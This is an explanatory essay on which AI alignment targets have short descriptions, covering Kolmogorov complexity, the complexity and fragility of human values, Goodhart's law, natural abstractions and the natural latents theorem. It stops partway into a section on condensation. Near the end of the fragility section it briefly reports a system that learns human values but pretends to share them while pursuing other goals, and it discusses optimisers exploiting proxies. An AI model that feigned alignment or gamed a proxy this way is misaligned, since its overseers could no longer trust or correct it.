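# Which alignment targets have short descriptions?

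## What does it mean for an alignment target to have a short description?

An alignment target is the property or goal that designers try to give an AI system. Candidates include human values as a whole, willingness to accept correction and shutdown, honesty, low impact on the world, and obedience to instructions. These targets differ in how good the outcome would be if designers succeeded, and in how much they would have to specify. A full account of what people care about might take many books, while "Tell the truth" takes three words but relies heavily on the listener already knowing what truth is.

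Many arguments in the field depend on this second difference, and the meanings of "short" and "simple" vary between them. The precise notion comes from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s.

### Description length

Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. The description length of an object x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

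K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of a sender who wants to transmit the first ten billion digits of pi. At four bits a digit, the message takes forty billion bits, and packing the digits more efficiently only reduces this to about 33 billion. But the sender could instead transmit a one-line formula for pi and let the receiver's computer calculate the digits, so their description length is tiny even though they look patternless.

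An alignment target has a description length once someone writes it as a procedure that takes a description of an outcome or action and returns a score. The description length is the length of the shortest procedure that returns the same scores.

Most objects have no short description. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits can shrink by more than ten bits. We therefore need a reason to expect that a particular target has a short description. No program can compute K, the length of the shortest description, for every string. If one could, another program could use it to find and print the first string whose description length exceeds a million bits. That second program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string would have a short description, which is a contradiction. Chaitin proved the stronger result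 that a formal theory cannot prove, for any particular string, that its description length exceeds a threshold of roughly the size of the theory's own axioms. Writing down a short description is enough to show that a target has one, but the claim that a target's shortest description is very long has to rest on evidence and argument, because no proof is available past Chaitin's threshold.

A reader who already knows something needs less. The conditional description length K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine also has y to hand:

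K(x|y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x }

Having y never hurts by more than a constant, since the program can ignore it, and it may help enormously.

Solomonoff turned description length into a probability. If U reads random bits, each chosen by a coin flip, a given program p comes up with probability 2^−|p|. The probability that U prints x is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that print x. The shortest programs contribute most of the sum, so it is roughly 2^−K(x). (The sum stays finite only if no valid program is the beginning of another, which modern definitions of K require.) A learner that starts from these weights has a simplicity prior, in which each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's initial weight.

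Each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its starting weight. Suppose two hypotheses about what a person wants both fit everything the person has done so far, and one takes 100 bits more to write down. The shorter one starts with 2^100 (about 10^30) times the weight. To overturn that, the learner needs about 100 further observations that the longer hypothesis predicts with certainty and to which the shorter one gives even odds. That is not many, but if the two hypotheses disagree only about situations that never come up in training, the learner goes on favouring the shorter one by a factor of 10^30, however wrong it is.

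None of this shows that the truth tends to be simple. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that Solomonoff's predictor provably converges because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and that the preference for short ones plays no clear role in the proof. Alignment needs only the weaker claim that if a learner favours short hypotheses, the length of the target's description affects what the learner ends up with.

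### The choice of language

All of these lengths depend on U, or in practice on the reference language used to write the description. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal languages (of the usual, efficient kind), there is a constant c such that the two description lengths of any object differ by at most c. This is because a program in one language can be translated into the other by putting an interpreter in front of it, so c is about the length of the interpreter. Bédard uses LISP and Python as an example. The constant stops mattering for long enough strings.

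The constant can be as large as one likes, so no length is long enough to make it negligible for every choice of language. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to change an existing language so that one very short program triggers some long program of the designer's choice. This can reverse the order of any two strings, so that the simpler becomes the more complex. For a single given sequence, Sterkenburg notes, the difference between two choices of machine "can be literally anything". Marcus Hutter, who built a general theory of AI on Kolmogorov complexity, writes in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that the choice is irrelevant for large-scale applications but "seriously hinders applications to 'small' problems".

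The choice of language matters most when describing a single short object, which is what we hope an alignment target is. Mathematically, there could be a language in which a one-bit command prints a complete account of human values, but the length would then have moved into the definition of the language. So the claim that a target "is 200 bits" means very little without a named language, and a 100-bit gap between two targets could disappear or reverse in another language if translating between the languages takes 10,000 bits. A comparison is still meaningful in a language that nobody built with the answer in mind.

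### Three senses of "short"

In alignment, the reference language is often a mind. People arguing about short targets then start to misunderstand each other, because they use at least three different quantities.

One sense of "short description" is plain description length, the number of bits needed to specify the target from scratch. *Introduction to Algorithmic Information Theory* (Szabo 1996) describes this as the data a sender must transmit when the receiver has no prior knowledge. The classic argument that human values have a long description uses this sense, and so do attempts to define agency or low impact with a formula over bare states and probabilities.

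Another is conditional description length, where y is the set of concepts a mind already has. The hypothesis of natural abstractions (concepts that many different kinds of mind would form from the same world) is a claim about this quantity. So is the proposal to point at human values instead of listing them. The claim that corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, has a simple core is mostly about this quantity too. The distinction matters because the description length of a world model together with a target is, up to a constant, the description length of the world model plus that of the target given a shortest program for the model. An AI system needs a world model to predict anything, so it acquires one anyway, and the designers only have to supply the description of the target given that model.

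Current practice already relies on this. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, is more than sixty pages long and still does not define "good" or "wise". An ethical term in it is meant to signify "whatever it normally does when used in that context". Leaving these terms undefined is a sensible way to shorten the document, but only if the model's concepts match those of the document's readers, which the document alone cannot establish.

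The remaining sense concerns training signal: how many examples, labels or corrections a learner needs before it has the target. Arguments about learning values from behaviour use it, and so do experiments on what trained models pick up easily. A standard result ties it to description length. Goldblum and colleagues, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), put the simplicity prior into a bound on error. Leaving aside a small correction to K, with probability at least 1 − δ a rule h that a learner fits to n examples satisfies

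true error ≤ error on the examples + √[ (K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

If the designers want the last term below 0.05 with 99% confidence, about 15,000 examples are enough for a rule of 100 bits, and about 140,000 for a rule of 1,000 bits. Wilson similarly argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that a very flexible neural network can still generalise well if it also has a bias towards compressible solutions.

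The number of examples needed depends less closely on description length than the formula suggests. The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, but a learner with the right concepts may need only a handful. Conversely, a cipher with a 128-bit key has a short description, but no feasible learner will recover it from the output. The bound also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the examples, which stops being true when a system starts changing the world to suit its target. No quantity of examples helps if the labels are wrong. If people label a convincing fake as good, "looks good to people" fits the data better than "is good".

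### What a concept costs

Suppose a system has 100,000 concepts and "human" is one of them. Picking one concept out of 100,000 takes log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17. A target built from ten such concepts takes about 170 bits, plus some for the grammar that joins them, which is very little compared with most software.

Now suppose that the system has no concept of a human but does have "feather" and "biped". The designers want it to keep at least one human alive, so they define a human as a featherless biped, a definition that tradition credits to Plato. This uses two concepts and takes, say, 35 bits with the connectives. But a plucked chicken, the traditional counterexample, also fits the definition. The designers can add "and not a chicken" for about 17 more bits, but then a plucked turkey still fits. The definition also wrongly excludes some humans, such as a person who has lost a leg.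 Each patch is short, but the list of patches may never end. The same target can therefore have a very short description for one mind and a very long one for another.

The figure of 17 bits also makes the easy case look easier than it is. It is only the length of the index number, and someone must already know which of the 100,000 entries is "human" and not, say, "human-shaped thing". Finding that out takes interpretability research, which the description length does not include.

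### Short and roughly right

"Featherless biped" picks out humans well enough in ordinary life, because people rarely meet a plucked chicken. It stops working when a capable system looks for the easiest way to satisfy it. A proxy stops being a good proxy once someone optimises for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. In the usual story, Soviet planners try two proxies with short descriptions, the number of nails a factory makes and their total weight. The factory makes tiny, useless nails when they reward number and lumps of steel when they reward weight.

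A description has to be robust as well as short, meaning that it still picks out what its author meant when a capable system optimises for it. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a mathematical formulation of this kind a "True Name" and argues that such formulations exist. His example of a formulation that isn't robust involves secure equipment that leaks a radio signal. The designers make sure that the leak has zero correlation with the secret signals inside, but an adversary still recovers information about them from higher-order statistics.

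For example, suppose the secret X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak is Y = X². The correlation between X and Y is zero because the positive and negative cases cancel. But Y still reveals whether X is zero, which is 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of information in X.

Wentworth fixes this by requiring zero mutual information instead. Mutual information is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H is the average uncertainty in bits, and it is zero only when the two signals are independent. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, no computation on Y can increase it. So if it is zero, the adversary can't learn anything from the radio leak by any method, even one nobody has thought of. This guarantee doesn't cover other leaks. Correlation and mutual information can each be defined in one line, so the length of the definitions doesn't indicate which one will stop the adversary.

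One reader of *Why Agent Foundations?* objected that mutual information is never exactly zero in practice, and that nobody could confirm it if it were. Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems come from failures of generalisation, not from approximation. His reply seems right, because if a proxy is within ε of the true score for every possible outcome, the outcome that maximises the proxy scores at most 2ε below the true best. A proxy that is close only in familiar cases has no such guarantee, and hard optimisation searches for unfamiliar ones. The argument therefore needs a bound over all possible outcomes, which is a demanding standard because designers can only measure how well a proxy does in the cases they have seen.

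Wentworth thinks human values might have a true name, or failing that, a pointer to them or corrigibility might. He concedes that people have sometimes managed without true names, since markets and reputation more or less solved the problem of bad nails long before anyone had a robust theory of either. Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes is more doubtful that useful targets have true names. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he argues that notions like manipulation and corrigibility feel simple because people think in terms of an uncaused free will. A system with a more accurate picture of human decisions might not have these concepts. If Byrnes is right, a target can have a short conditional description relative to human intuition but no robust definition.

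### Why shortness might matter

One reason is that there is less to convey, and so fewer places to go wrong. The other is that a short description is easier to check. Fewer than 2^21 programs, about two million, are 20 bits long or less. If each wrong candidate has an even chance of passing any given test, the expected number that pass 40 tests is about 1/500,000, so a 20-bit description that passes them all is very probably the right one. Among descriptions of up to 200 bits, around 2^161 wrong ones would pass the same tests. The assumption of even chances is optimistic, because a good proxy passes nearly every test drawn from ordinary life. Ruling it out takes strange cases, such as the plucked chicken, which someone has to think of.

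Even if a target is short and robust, developers still have to make a system pursue it. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025) notes that making a system based on deep networks reliably pursue any goal is a substantial challenge in itself. How much brevity should count when choosing what to research depends partly on how much of the total difficulty comes from this challenge.

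## Why might human values have no short description?

Human values as a whole are the most ambitious alignment target, and the one that people in the field most often say needs a long description. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, made this claim central to his work. The fullest statement of it is *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment.

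### What the thesis claims

Arbital summarizes the thesis as "There's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences", where "simple" means having low Kolmogorov complexity. According to the thesis, if programmers had to finish an AI system and then cut it off from any further information about people, the system would not do even adequately well unless its preferences already contained a large amount of data.

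The word "non-meta" exempts solutions that add a level of indirection, as Yudkowsky explained to a reader. Examples are a system that models what people want and then does that, and one that notices ambiguities in its labelled examples and asks about them. Another is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The thesis therefore allows for a short pointer to human values, even if the values themselves can only be described at length.

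Arbital also limits the thesis to descriptions that developers could find and use, which excludes some short ones. For example, a Turing machine with 100 states might pick out something like human values by re-running evolution billions of times until a species like ours appeared. This would count as a short description because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, but nobody could run the machine, and doing so would mean creating and discarding billions of intelligent species.

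Readers often confuse the complexity thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Yudkowsky argues for orthogonality in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He imagines a mind that prefers a happy civilisation to a universe full of paperclips. Reversing the step in its algorithm where that preference enters would produce a slightly different mind that prefers the paperclips. If orthogonality is true, intelligence alone won't make a system good, but making it good might still take only one line of code. The complexity thesis rules this out because it holds that human values have no short description.

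Fragility of value is the further claim that leaving out a small part of human values could lose nearly everything. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't reach someone 90% similar to your friend. But evidence that human values have a long description is not evidence that they are fragile. A ten-digit phone number is fragile, yet it takes only about 33 bits. A digital photograph may take millions of bits, and you can still recognise the person in it after a fault has scrambled a twentieth of the pixels.

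### Frankena's list

The usual evidence for complexity is how many different things people care about. Frankena's textbook *Ethics* lists things that philosophers have proposed as good in themselves, including life, consciousness, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), the list covers the answers of almost every philosopher who has asked what is good in itself, although it doesn't explicitly include wilderness or animal species.

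A long list of human values could still have a short description if people wanted most of the items only as a means to one of them. Arbital tests this by asking what a very powerful system would do if that one item were its only goal. For example, people might want freedom only because a bit more of it usually makes them a bit happier. But a system that could do anything, and whose only goal was happiness, would have much better options than giving people freedom, such as manufacturing vast numbers of brains and fixing each at maximum happiness. If that outcome seems terrible to you, you want freedom (or something else on the list) for its own sake.

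Each item also needs a longer description than it seems to. In an Arbital example, someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI system. The system first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a convincing simulation. The person objects that relationships should be real, and the system asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something that the earlier answers did not imply.

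Frankena's conclusions fit the thesis less well. He warns that the items overlap, and he traces their goodness to two factors, satisfaction and excellence. But he thinks that satisfaction comes in kinds too different to measure on one scale, and that gymnastics, science, art and moral conduct each have their own standard of excellence. "Satisfaction and excellence" is therefore a sufficient description only for a reader who already knows, for example, what good gymnastics is. A description for other readers would have to explain these things too, and the explanations would make up most of its length.

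### The record of one-principle theories

People have often tried to reduce human values to one principle. Frankena describes a long tradition of arguing that human beings always aim at one thing, and so that thing is the good. Different philosophers have said it is pleasure, excellence, communion with God, power or self-realisation. According to Arbital, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce human values to finding better ways of compressing sensory information.

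Arbital argues that we should expect attempts to find a short formula for human values to fail, because most strings can't be compressed. But that only counts against a short formula if human values resemble a string picked at random. Before Newton, the orbits of the planets would have looked like a long table of numbers, yet they turned out to have a short description. We can use the counting argument as a starting point if we know nothing about how values arose.

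Philosophers' failure to find a short formula for human values is better evidence that nobody will find one soon than that none exists. There are about 2^101 programs of up to 100 bits, and philosophers have tried a few dozen ideas, all of them easy to express in a human language.

*Underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels*, another entry by the same circle of writers, suggests that goodness feels simple because the brain computes how good something is and passes on only the result, as a fairly simple quantity. We would then feel that it should be easy to tell a system to produce "high-value happiness" and not the weird, low-value kind. This explanation removes one reason to think values are simple, but it doesn't show that the brain's computation is long.

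### Evolution's many drives

A better argument for complexity is about where human motives came from. Natural selection favours genes only for leaving more copies of themselves. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asked why it did not produce people who care only about spreading their genes. Such people would eat because food helps them reproduce, and would have no interest in contraception or in sweets that harmed their health.

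He answers that evolution works by small changes and cannot redesign a brain from scratch. Animals learned from rewards long before any of them could reason about their descendants. An animal could not work out that eating fat in autumn would help it breed in spring, but it ate the fat anyway if its brain made fat taste good. Separate rewards evolved for food, sex, status, helping relatives and discovering things. When human ancestors became able to plan, they used that ability to pursue the rewards they already had. Selection for reproduction alone had therefore produced many separate desires, which now operate whether or not they help anyone reproduce.

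This argument is more convincing than counting strings because it is based on a process that we would expect to produce a messy result. We still can't tell from it how long a description of that result would be.

### The genome bound

The inborn part of human values, meaning the drives a newborn inherits through DNA, has a description length of at most about 775 megabytes, given a cell that can read the genome and a womb for the baby to grow in. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits, so the whole sequence takes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

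The genome's limit of 775 megabytes is the length of nearly a thousand long books, so it doesn't show that values are fairly simple. Most of the genome surely has nothing to do with motives, but even one percent of it would be 62 million bits. Arbital explains the thesis with the example of a 1,000-byte specification, and the genome's limit is 775,000 times higher, so it cannot count against the thesis.

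The limit set by the genome is high, and it also leaves out everything that people learn. No one is born with an attachment to a particular friend, language or religion. A child who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 146 million words. At roughly ten bits a word, that is more than 180 megabytes from speech alone. Only some of this affects what the child comes to value, but experience can supply information on a similar scale to the genome.

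### The generator or the result?

The inborn part might be far below the cap. Some researchers guess that the brain's innate reward system would take only dozens or hundreds of lines of pseudocode. They compare it with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, which takes one line to write. From this reward it learned a value function, a neural network of millions of bits that estimates how good any position is. On this view, a person also starts with a short reward function and ends up with very detailed preferences. The reward function still has to be right, because reversing the sign of AlphaZero's reward would lead it to learn completely different judgements.

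However, the "millions of bits" are the size of the stored network, which isn't the same as its description length. AlphaZero used no human games, so anyone with the training code, the rules of chess and the random numbers from the original run could in principle reproduce the network. A short program can generate suitable random numbers from a short seed. The value function can therefore have a short description in Kolmogorov's sense, as ten billion digits of pi do, although it is long to write down without repeating the training.

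Unlike AlphaZero, humans learn from a world that isn't inside the program. To reproduce one person's adult values, you would need the reward function, the learning algorithm and a record of what happened to that person. The more that different lives lead to the same values, the less of that record you would need. Two AlphaZero runs with different random numbers should agree about most positions, since chess has right answers. People from different cultures agree about some things, such as that pain is bad, but disagree about many others.

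"Human values" could mean the generator or the result, but the generator is a poor target. A machine with a copy of the human hunger reward would want to eat, but wouldn't particularly want people to be fed. People don't usually care about the generator either. Parents who learn which brain circuit makes them love their children don't conclude that a drug acting on the same circuit would do just as well.

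The evaluation function of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had about 8,000 parts. These were a means of winning to its engineers, who could have replaced them all with new ones designed for the same goal. One critic of the complexity thesis concluded that human drives are implementation details too. But if Deep Blue had cared about each part for its own sake, replacing the parts would have destroyed what it cared about, whatever its engineers wanted. People care in this way about the things evolution shaped them to value, so the alignment target has to be those values, or a pointer to them.

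### Would reflection make values simpler?

The result may not be final, because people revise what they care about. Someone reaches what philosophers call "reflective equilibrium" when they have adjusted their principles and particular judgements in light of each other until the two agree. Sceptics of the complexity thesis argue that the evolutionary story explains only what people are like before they reflect, and that many apparent values might be habits we would drop once we reflected.

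Boredom is one of their examples. Someone who often wishes to be less easily bored need not want boredom in an ideal future. If they ask what would be wrong with a world without it, they may find only that they want to seem like a person who enjoys challenges, and they may not want to build the future on that. Some of the complexity in our brains also clearly isn't part of what we value. A person with Tourette's syndrome, for example, may shout obscenities without valuing it. The LessWrong Wiki concedes that the morally relevant values might be a small, manageable subset of all human values.

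Defenders reply that anyone who claims human values are simple needs to give evidence. Very few possible goals have short descriptions, and brains are full of accidental detail, which is extremely unlikely to have a short summary. But this is the counting argument again, and sceptics can answer that plenty of things, including much of mathematics, do have short descriptions. Defenders would still have to show that the outcome of reflection isn't one of them.

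A more specific reply is that some values give people a reason to keep them. If you love your family, you have a reason not to edit that love away, and the same goes for a desire for varied experience. This seems right, but the result of reflection also depends on a person's initial attitude toward simplicity. Someone who distrusts simplification will start by guarding against it, while someone who finds simple theories beautiful will start by dropping exceptions. Both could reflect carefully and end up with values whose descriptions differ greatly in length, so there may be no single answer to how long the description of human values is after reflection.

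People also disagree about how much this matters in practice. A reader of the Arbital entry argued that even if everyone were certain that they wanted only diamonds, we still wouldn't be ready to commit irrevocably to one exact specification of what we want. On this view, uncertainty about the right formula is enough to rule out fixing one, whatever its length. Yudkowsky answered that complexity still matters for modest requests, such as getting a system to paint all the cars pink without covering the galaxy in pink cars. The reader seems to be right about ultimate goals. Yudkowsky's answer concerns a different target, a limited task with few side effects, which could have a short description even if human values don't.

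### Hedonists

Some philosophers think value is simple. Hedonism holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad, and *Value Theory* (2014) calls it the simplest theory of value because it has one dimension. Epicurus, Bentham and Henry Sidgwick all defended it.

Hedonists still have to settle many questions before a machine could use their theory, such as whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, whether a program feels more pleasure if it stores a bigger number in memory, whether to maximise the total or the average, and what to do if the universe is infinite. Answering such questions adds little to the length of the description, even though critics take them as a sign that hedonism is complex. Twenty questions with four possible answers each add only 40 bits. The definition of pleasure itself in physical terms, however, might be long.

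In *Principia Qualia*, Johnson (2017) offers a "relatively simple hypothesis" about what makes an experience feel good or bad, which he intends to be mathematical and testable. He thinks pleasure looks messy in the brain because researchers describe it at the wrong level. If a theory like this worked, hedonism could have a short and exact description.

Hedonism shows that a theory of value can be short, but that doesn't make it the right target, and a system that followed it would be aiming at something most people reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts G. E. Moore's objection that a hedonist must prefer a world with nothing but pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty. Moore found this absurd, and most philosophers who have written about intrinsic value are not hedonists. Some hedonists answer that we have direct access to the goodness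 of pleasure, which we lack for everything else. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this a bad argument, because introspection could reveal that pleasure is good without revealing that friendship isn't.

### A future without novelty

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost all human values but no sense of boredom. It would find the single best experience and replay it forever. In his second example, a mind that values the right feelings, but not the real events those feelings are about, would feel forever that it had just made a discovery or helped a friend. In his third, a mind that values everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with no one there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky isn't sure this case is possible.

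Yudkowsky argues that a capable mind need not have human boredom, even though boredom is useful. His argument relies on the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. A system designed to maximize its score has a reason to try new options while it might still find a better one. Once further search isn't worthwhile, it should repeat the best option it has found. People would still get bored at that point, because they want novelty for its own sake.

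Adding the word "novelty" doesn't fix the problem either, because any definition of novelty has to specify which repetitions matter. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* points out that people don't mind breathing the same way every day, but would hate to play one level of a video game forever. Changing the colours of the pixels slightly each time wouldn't help.

These cases make it plausible that removing a whole component of human values could be disastrous. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that this implies little about smaller errors. She writes that one could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. But image generators almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. A system that learns from many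 examples makes different and usually smaller mistakes.

A toy model shows how both of them can be right. Suppose a future is worth √(ab), where a and b are the shares of resources that go to joy and novelty. The best split is half and half, which is worth 0.5. A system that ignores novelty puts everything into joy and produces a future worth nothing. A system that weights joy at 55% and novelty at 45% splits its resources in that proportion and gets √0.2475 ≈ 0.497, or 99.5% of the best possible value. The result also depends heavily on how the goods combine. If the future were worth √a + √b instead, ignoring novelty would still leave 71% of the best possible value.

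Grace says she can't think of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* offers a candidate. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians only want to minimise suffering. They are often very similar people, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would leave it empty. In the toy model, though, this difference is a missing component, because a negative utilitarian who gave happiness even a tiny positive weight would also choose a universe full of bliss, as long as it contained no suffering. The example does show that a catastrophic error can have a very short description.

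A more serious objection to the faces argument concerns optimisation. A face generator produces typical faces, but searching for the image that a face-recognition program scores highest may produce something that doesn't look human at all. A system that pursues values by searching for the highest score resembles the second case. Defenders of Grace's argument reply that people make faces with generators because they work better than recognisers, and that future AI systems may not search for extremes either. Who is right depends on how developers build those systems. Small average errors may be tolerable if the systems mostly imitate good examples, but if they search hard for the best outcome, a learned account of human values has to be accurate even for futures unlike anything in its training data. Grace also describes a failure that accuracy wouldn't prevent, in which a system learns what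 people value and pretends to share those values while pursuing something else.

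## Would a different kind of mind already have the concepts we need?

The number of bits needed to describe human values to an AI system depends on which concepts the system already has. If people divide up the world as they do because of quirks in human brains, a different kind of mind will divide it up differently, and designers will have to explain every concept they use. But if human concepts reflect the structure of the world, the system will learn them anyway, and designers will only have to indicate which ones they mean.

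### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth defends the more hopeful answer. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he splits this answer into three claims. The first is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters to things far away. The second is that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries. The third is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

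A gear, for example, contains a huge number of atoms, but you only need its rotation angle to predict the rest of the gearbox. Similarly, about a dozen variables out of billions are enough to determine the speed of a sled on a slope, and others that early scientists might have suspected, such as the phase of the moon, can be ignored. Wentworth explains this partly by chaos. When balls bounce around a closed box without losing energy, their number and total energy stay the same, but any small uncertainty about where they started grows until their individual positions can no longer be predicted. After a while, the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box are all that any observer can usefully know about it, whatever kind of brain the observer has.

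If the hypothesis is true, many alignment targets have a much shorter conditional description. Suppose designers want a system to leave trees standing. If the system already has the concept "tree", picking out that concept takes about 17 bits, as it did for "human" in the earlier example. Wentworth considers the opposite extreme, a system that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. It could predict forests perfectly, but its designers would have to describe a tree in terms of fields, which would take an enormous number of bits.

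Wentworth's favourite everyday evidence is that children learn a new word from a handful of examples. There are 2^1000 ways to sort 1,000 objects into dogs and non-dogs, so a child who considered all of them would need a label for every object. If the child already has 100,000 candidate concepts and each example rules out half of those remaining, 17 examples are enough. In the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth adds that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, meaning that none has others arbitrarily close to it. A slightly inaccurate pointer would therefore still pick out the right concept. People can also point at a concept long before they know what it contains. For example, people talked about trees long before microscopes showed that wood consists of cells, and the discovery didn't change which things they meant.

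One reader objected that people with nearly identical brains often have different concepts. For example, traditional Polynesian navigators follow a voyage by imagining a reference island and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the island was a refuge for emergencies, although it sometimes didn't exist. Wentworth accepts that people use different natural abstractions depending on their needs and surroundings. A tribe on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow. He claims only that two people who both have a concept of snow won't have slightly different concepts of it.

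That concession means a concept can be natural even if a particular system doesn't use it. Another reader accepted that useful abstractions exist but not that they are unique. On this view, a system might have our concepts among many others, and designers would need a reliable way to find ours.

### When one mind's concept is a function of another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a version of the convergence claim in *Natural Latents*. In their setup, Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. This possibility, made famous by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, means that agreement on predictions doesn't guarantee agreement on concepts. The theorem gives conditions under which Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could in principle work out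 hers.

It uses two conditions. A latent Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once you know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls, because earlier rolls tell you nothing about later ones if you already know the bias. A latent is *redundant* if each observable determines it alone:

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

For instance, you can tell a bicycle's colour from any one of several small patches of a photograph. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent "natural" if it meets both conditions.

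Their main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let M be a mediator and R a redundant variable. Since each observable determines R, we can write R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Once you know M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal R, so R is independent of itself given M. This is only possible if R is constant given M, which means that M determines R.

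Now suppose Alice's latent is natural. Bob's latent explains how X₁ and X₂ are related, so it mediates between them and therefore determines Alice's latent. This holds for every mediating latent Bob could use, and no weaker condition would guarantee it. Bob might use X₁ as his latent, since it trivially mediates between itself and X₂. The guarantee has to cover this case, so X₁ must determine Alice's latent. X₂ must also determine it for the same reason, so her latent is redundant.

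Temperature is the standard example. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the exact molecular states of two small regions, some distance apart, in a sealed container of gas at equilibrium. A cube of air a thirtieth of a millimetre across holds about a trillion molecules, enough to fix the temperature to about one part in a million. Temperature is redundant because either region gives nearly the same answer. It also mediates between the regions, because chaos has scrambled everything else, so once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about one region from the details of the other. Any theory that explains how the regions are related must therefore contain the temperature in some form, even if the theory's inventor has never thought of temperature.

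These conditions rarely hold exactly, but the theorem allows for approximation. If M mediates exactly and each observable determines R to within ε bits, then M leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about R. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which here shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, and the median is nearly redundant because both batches usually have the same median.

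Seeing the second batch reduces the average uncertainty about the first batch's median from 1 bit to 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the bias then determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. We can check the 0.058 roughly by hand. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only for coins within 0.03 of fair. These are about 6% of all coins, with up to 1 bit of uncertainty each. The median isn't a natural latent, though, because it doesn't mediate. Coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time almost always have the same median, so the batches are still correlated after you learn the median.

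The error is an average, so even a small error doesn't make a definition robust when a system optimises for the concept. Someone choosing the coin could pick a perfectly fair one, and the two medians would then agree only about half the time.

### What the theorem assumes

Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and divide that part of the world into the same two pieces. Bob's latent must also explain the whole relationship between the pieces.

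Alice's concept must be a natural latent, and many useful variables aren't. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are readings from two thermometers, each off by a few degrees. The true temperature explains why the readings are correlated, but neither reading determines it, so it isn't redundant. What a person wants may be more like this than like the gas, since a single action is noisy evidence of what they want. Pooling the evidence can help. A die's bias can be estimated well from 500 rolls but not from one, so the bias is approximately natural over two batches of 500. Similarly, many years of someone's choices might determine what they want, provided that it stays the same.

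This theorem also doesn't guarantee a short description. Bob's latent leaves little uncertainty about Alice's, but the function that translates between them could still need a very long program. If Bob stored a million possible temperatures under arbitrary labels, a table for translating the labels would take more than 18 million bits. A mind with limited resources has no obvious reason to use arbitrary labels. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited bandwidth will tend to represent the natural latent itself, because every other mediator contains at least as much information. This step would make the pointer short, and it is plausible, but they argue for it only informally.

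### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with whole systems of concepts. Demski, in *Condensation* (2025), explains it with the example of an information desk that keeps its answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A guest may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The only goal is to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch.

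Suppose fluid mechanics takes 60 pages and population dynamics takes 50, and both include the same 20 pages on differential equations. Here is what the clerk has to fetch under three arrangements:

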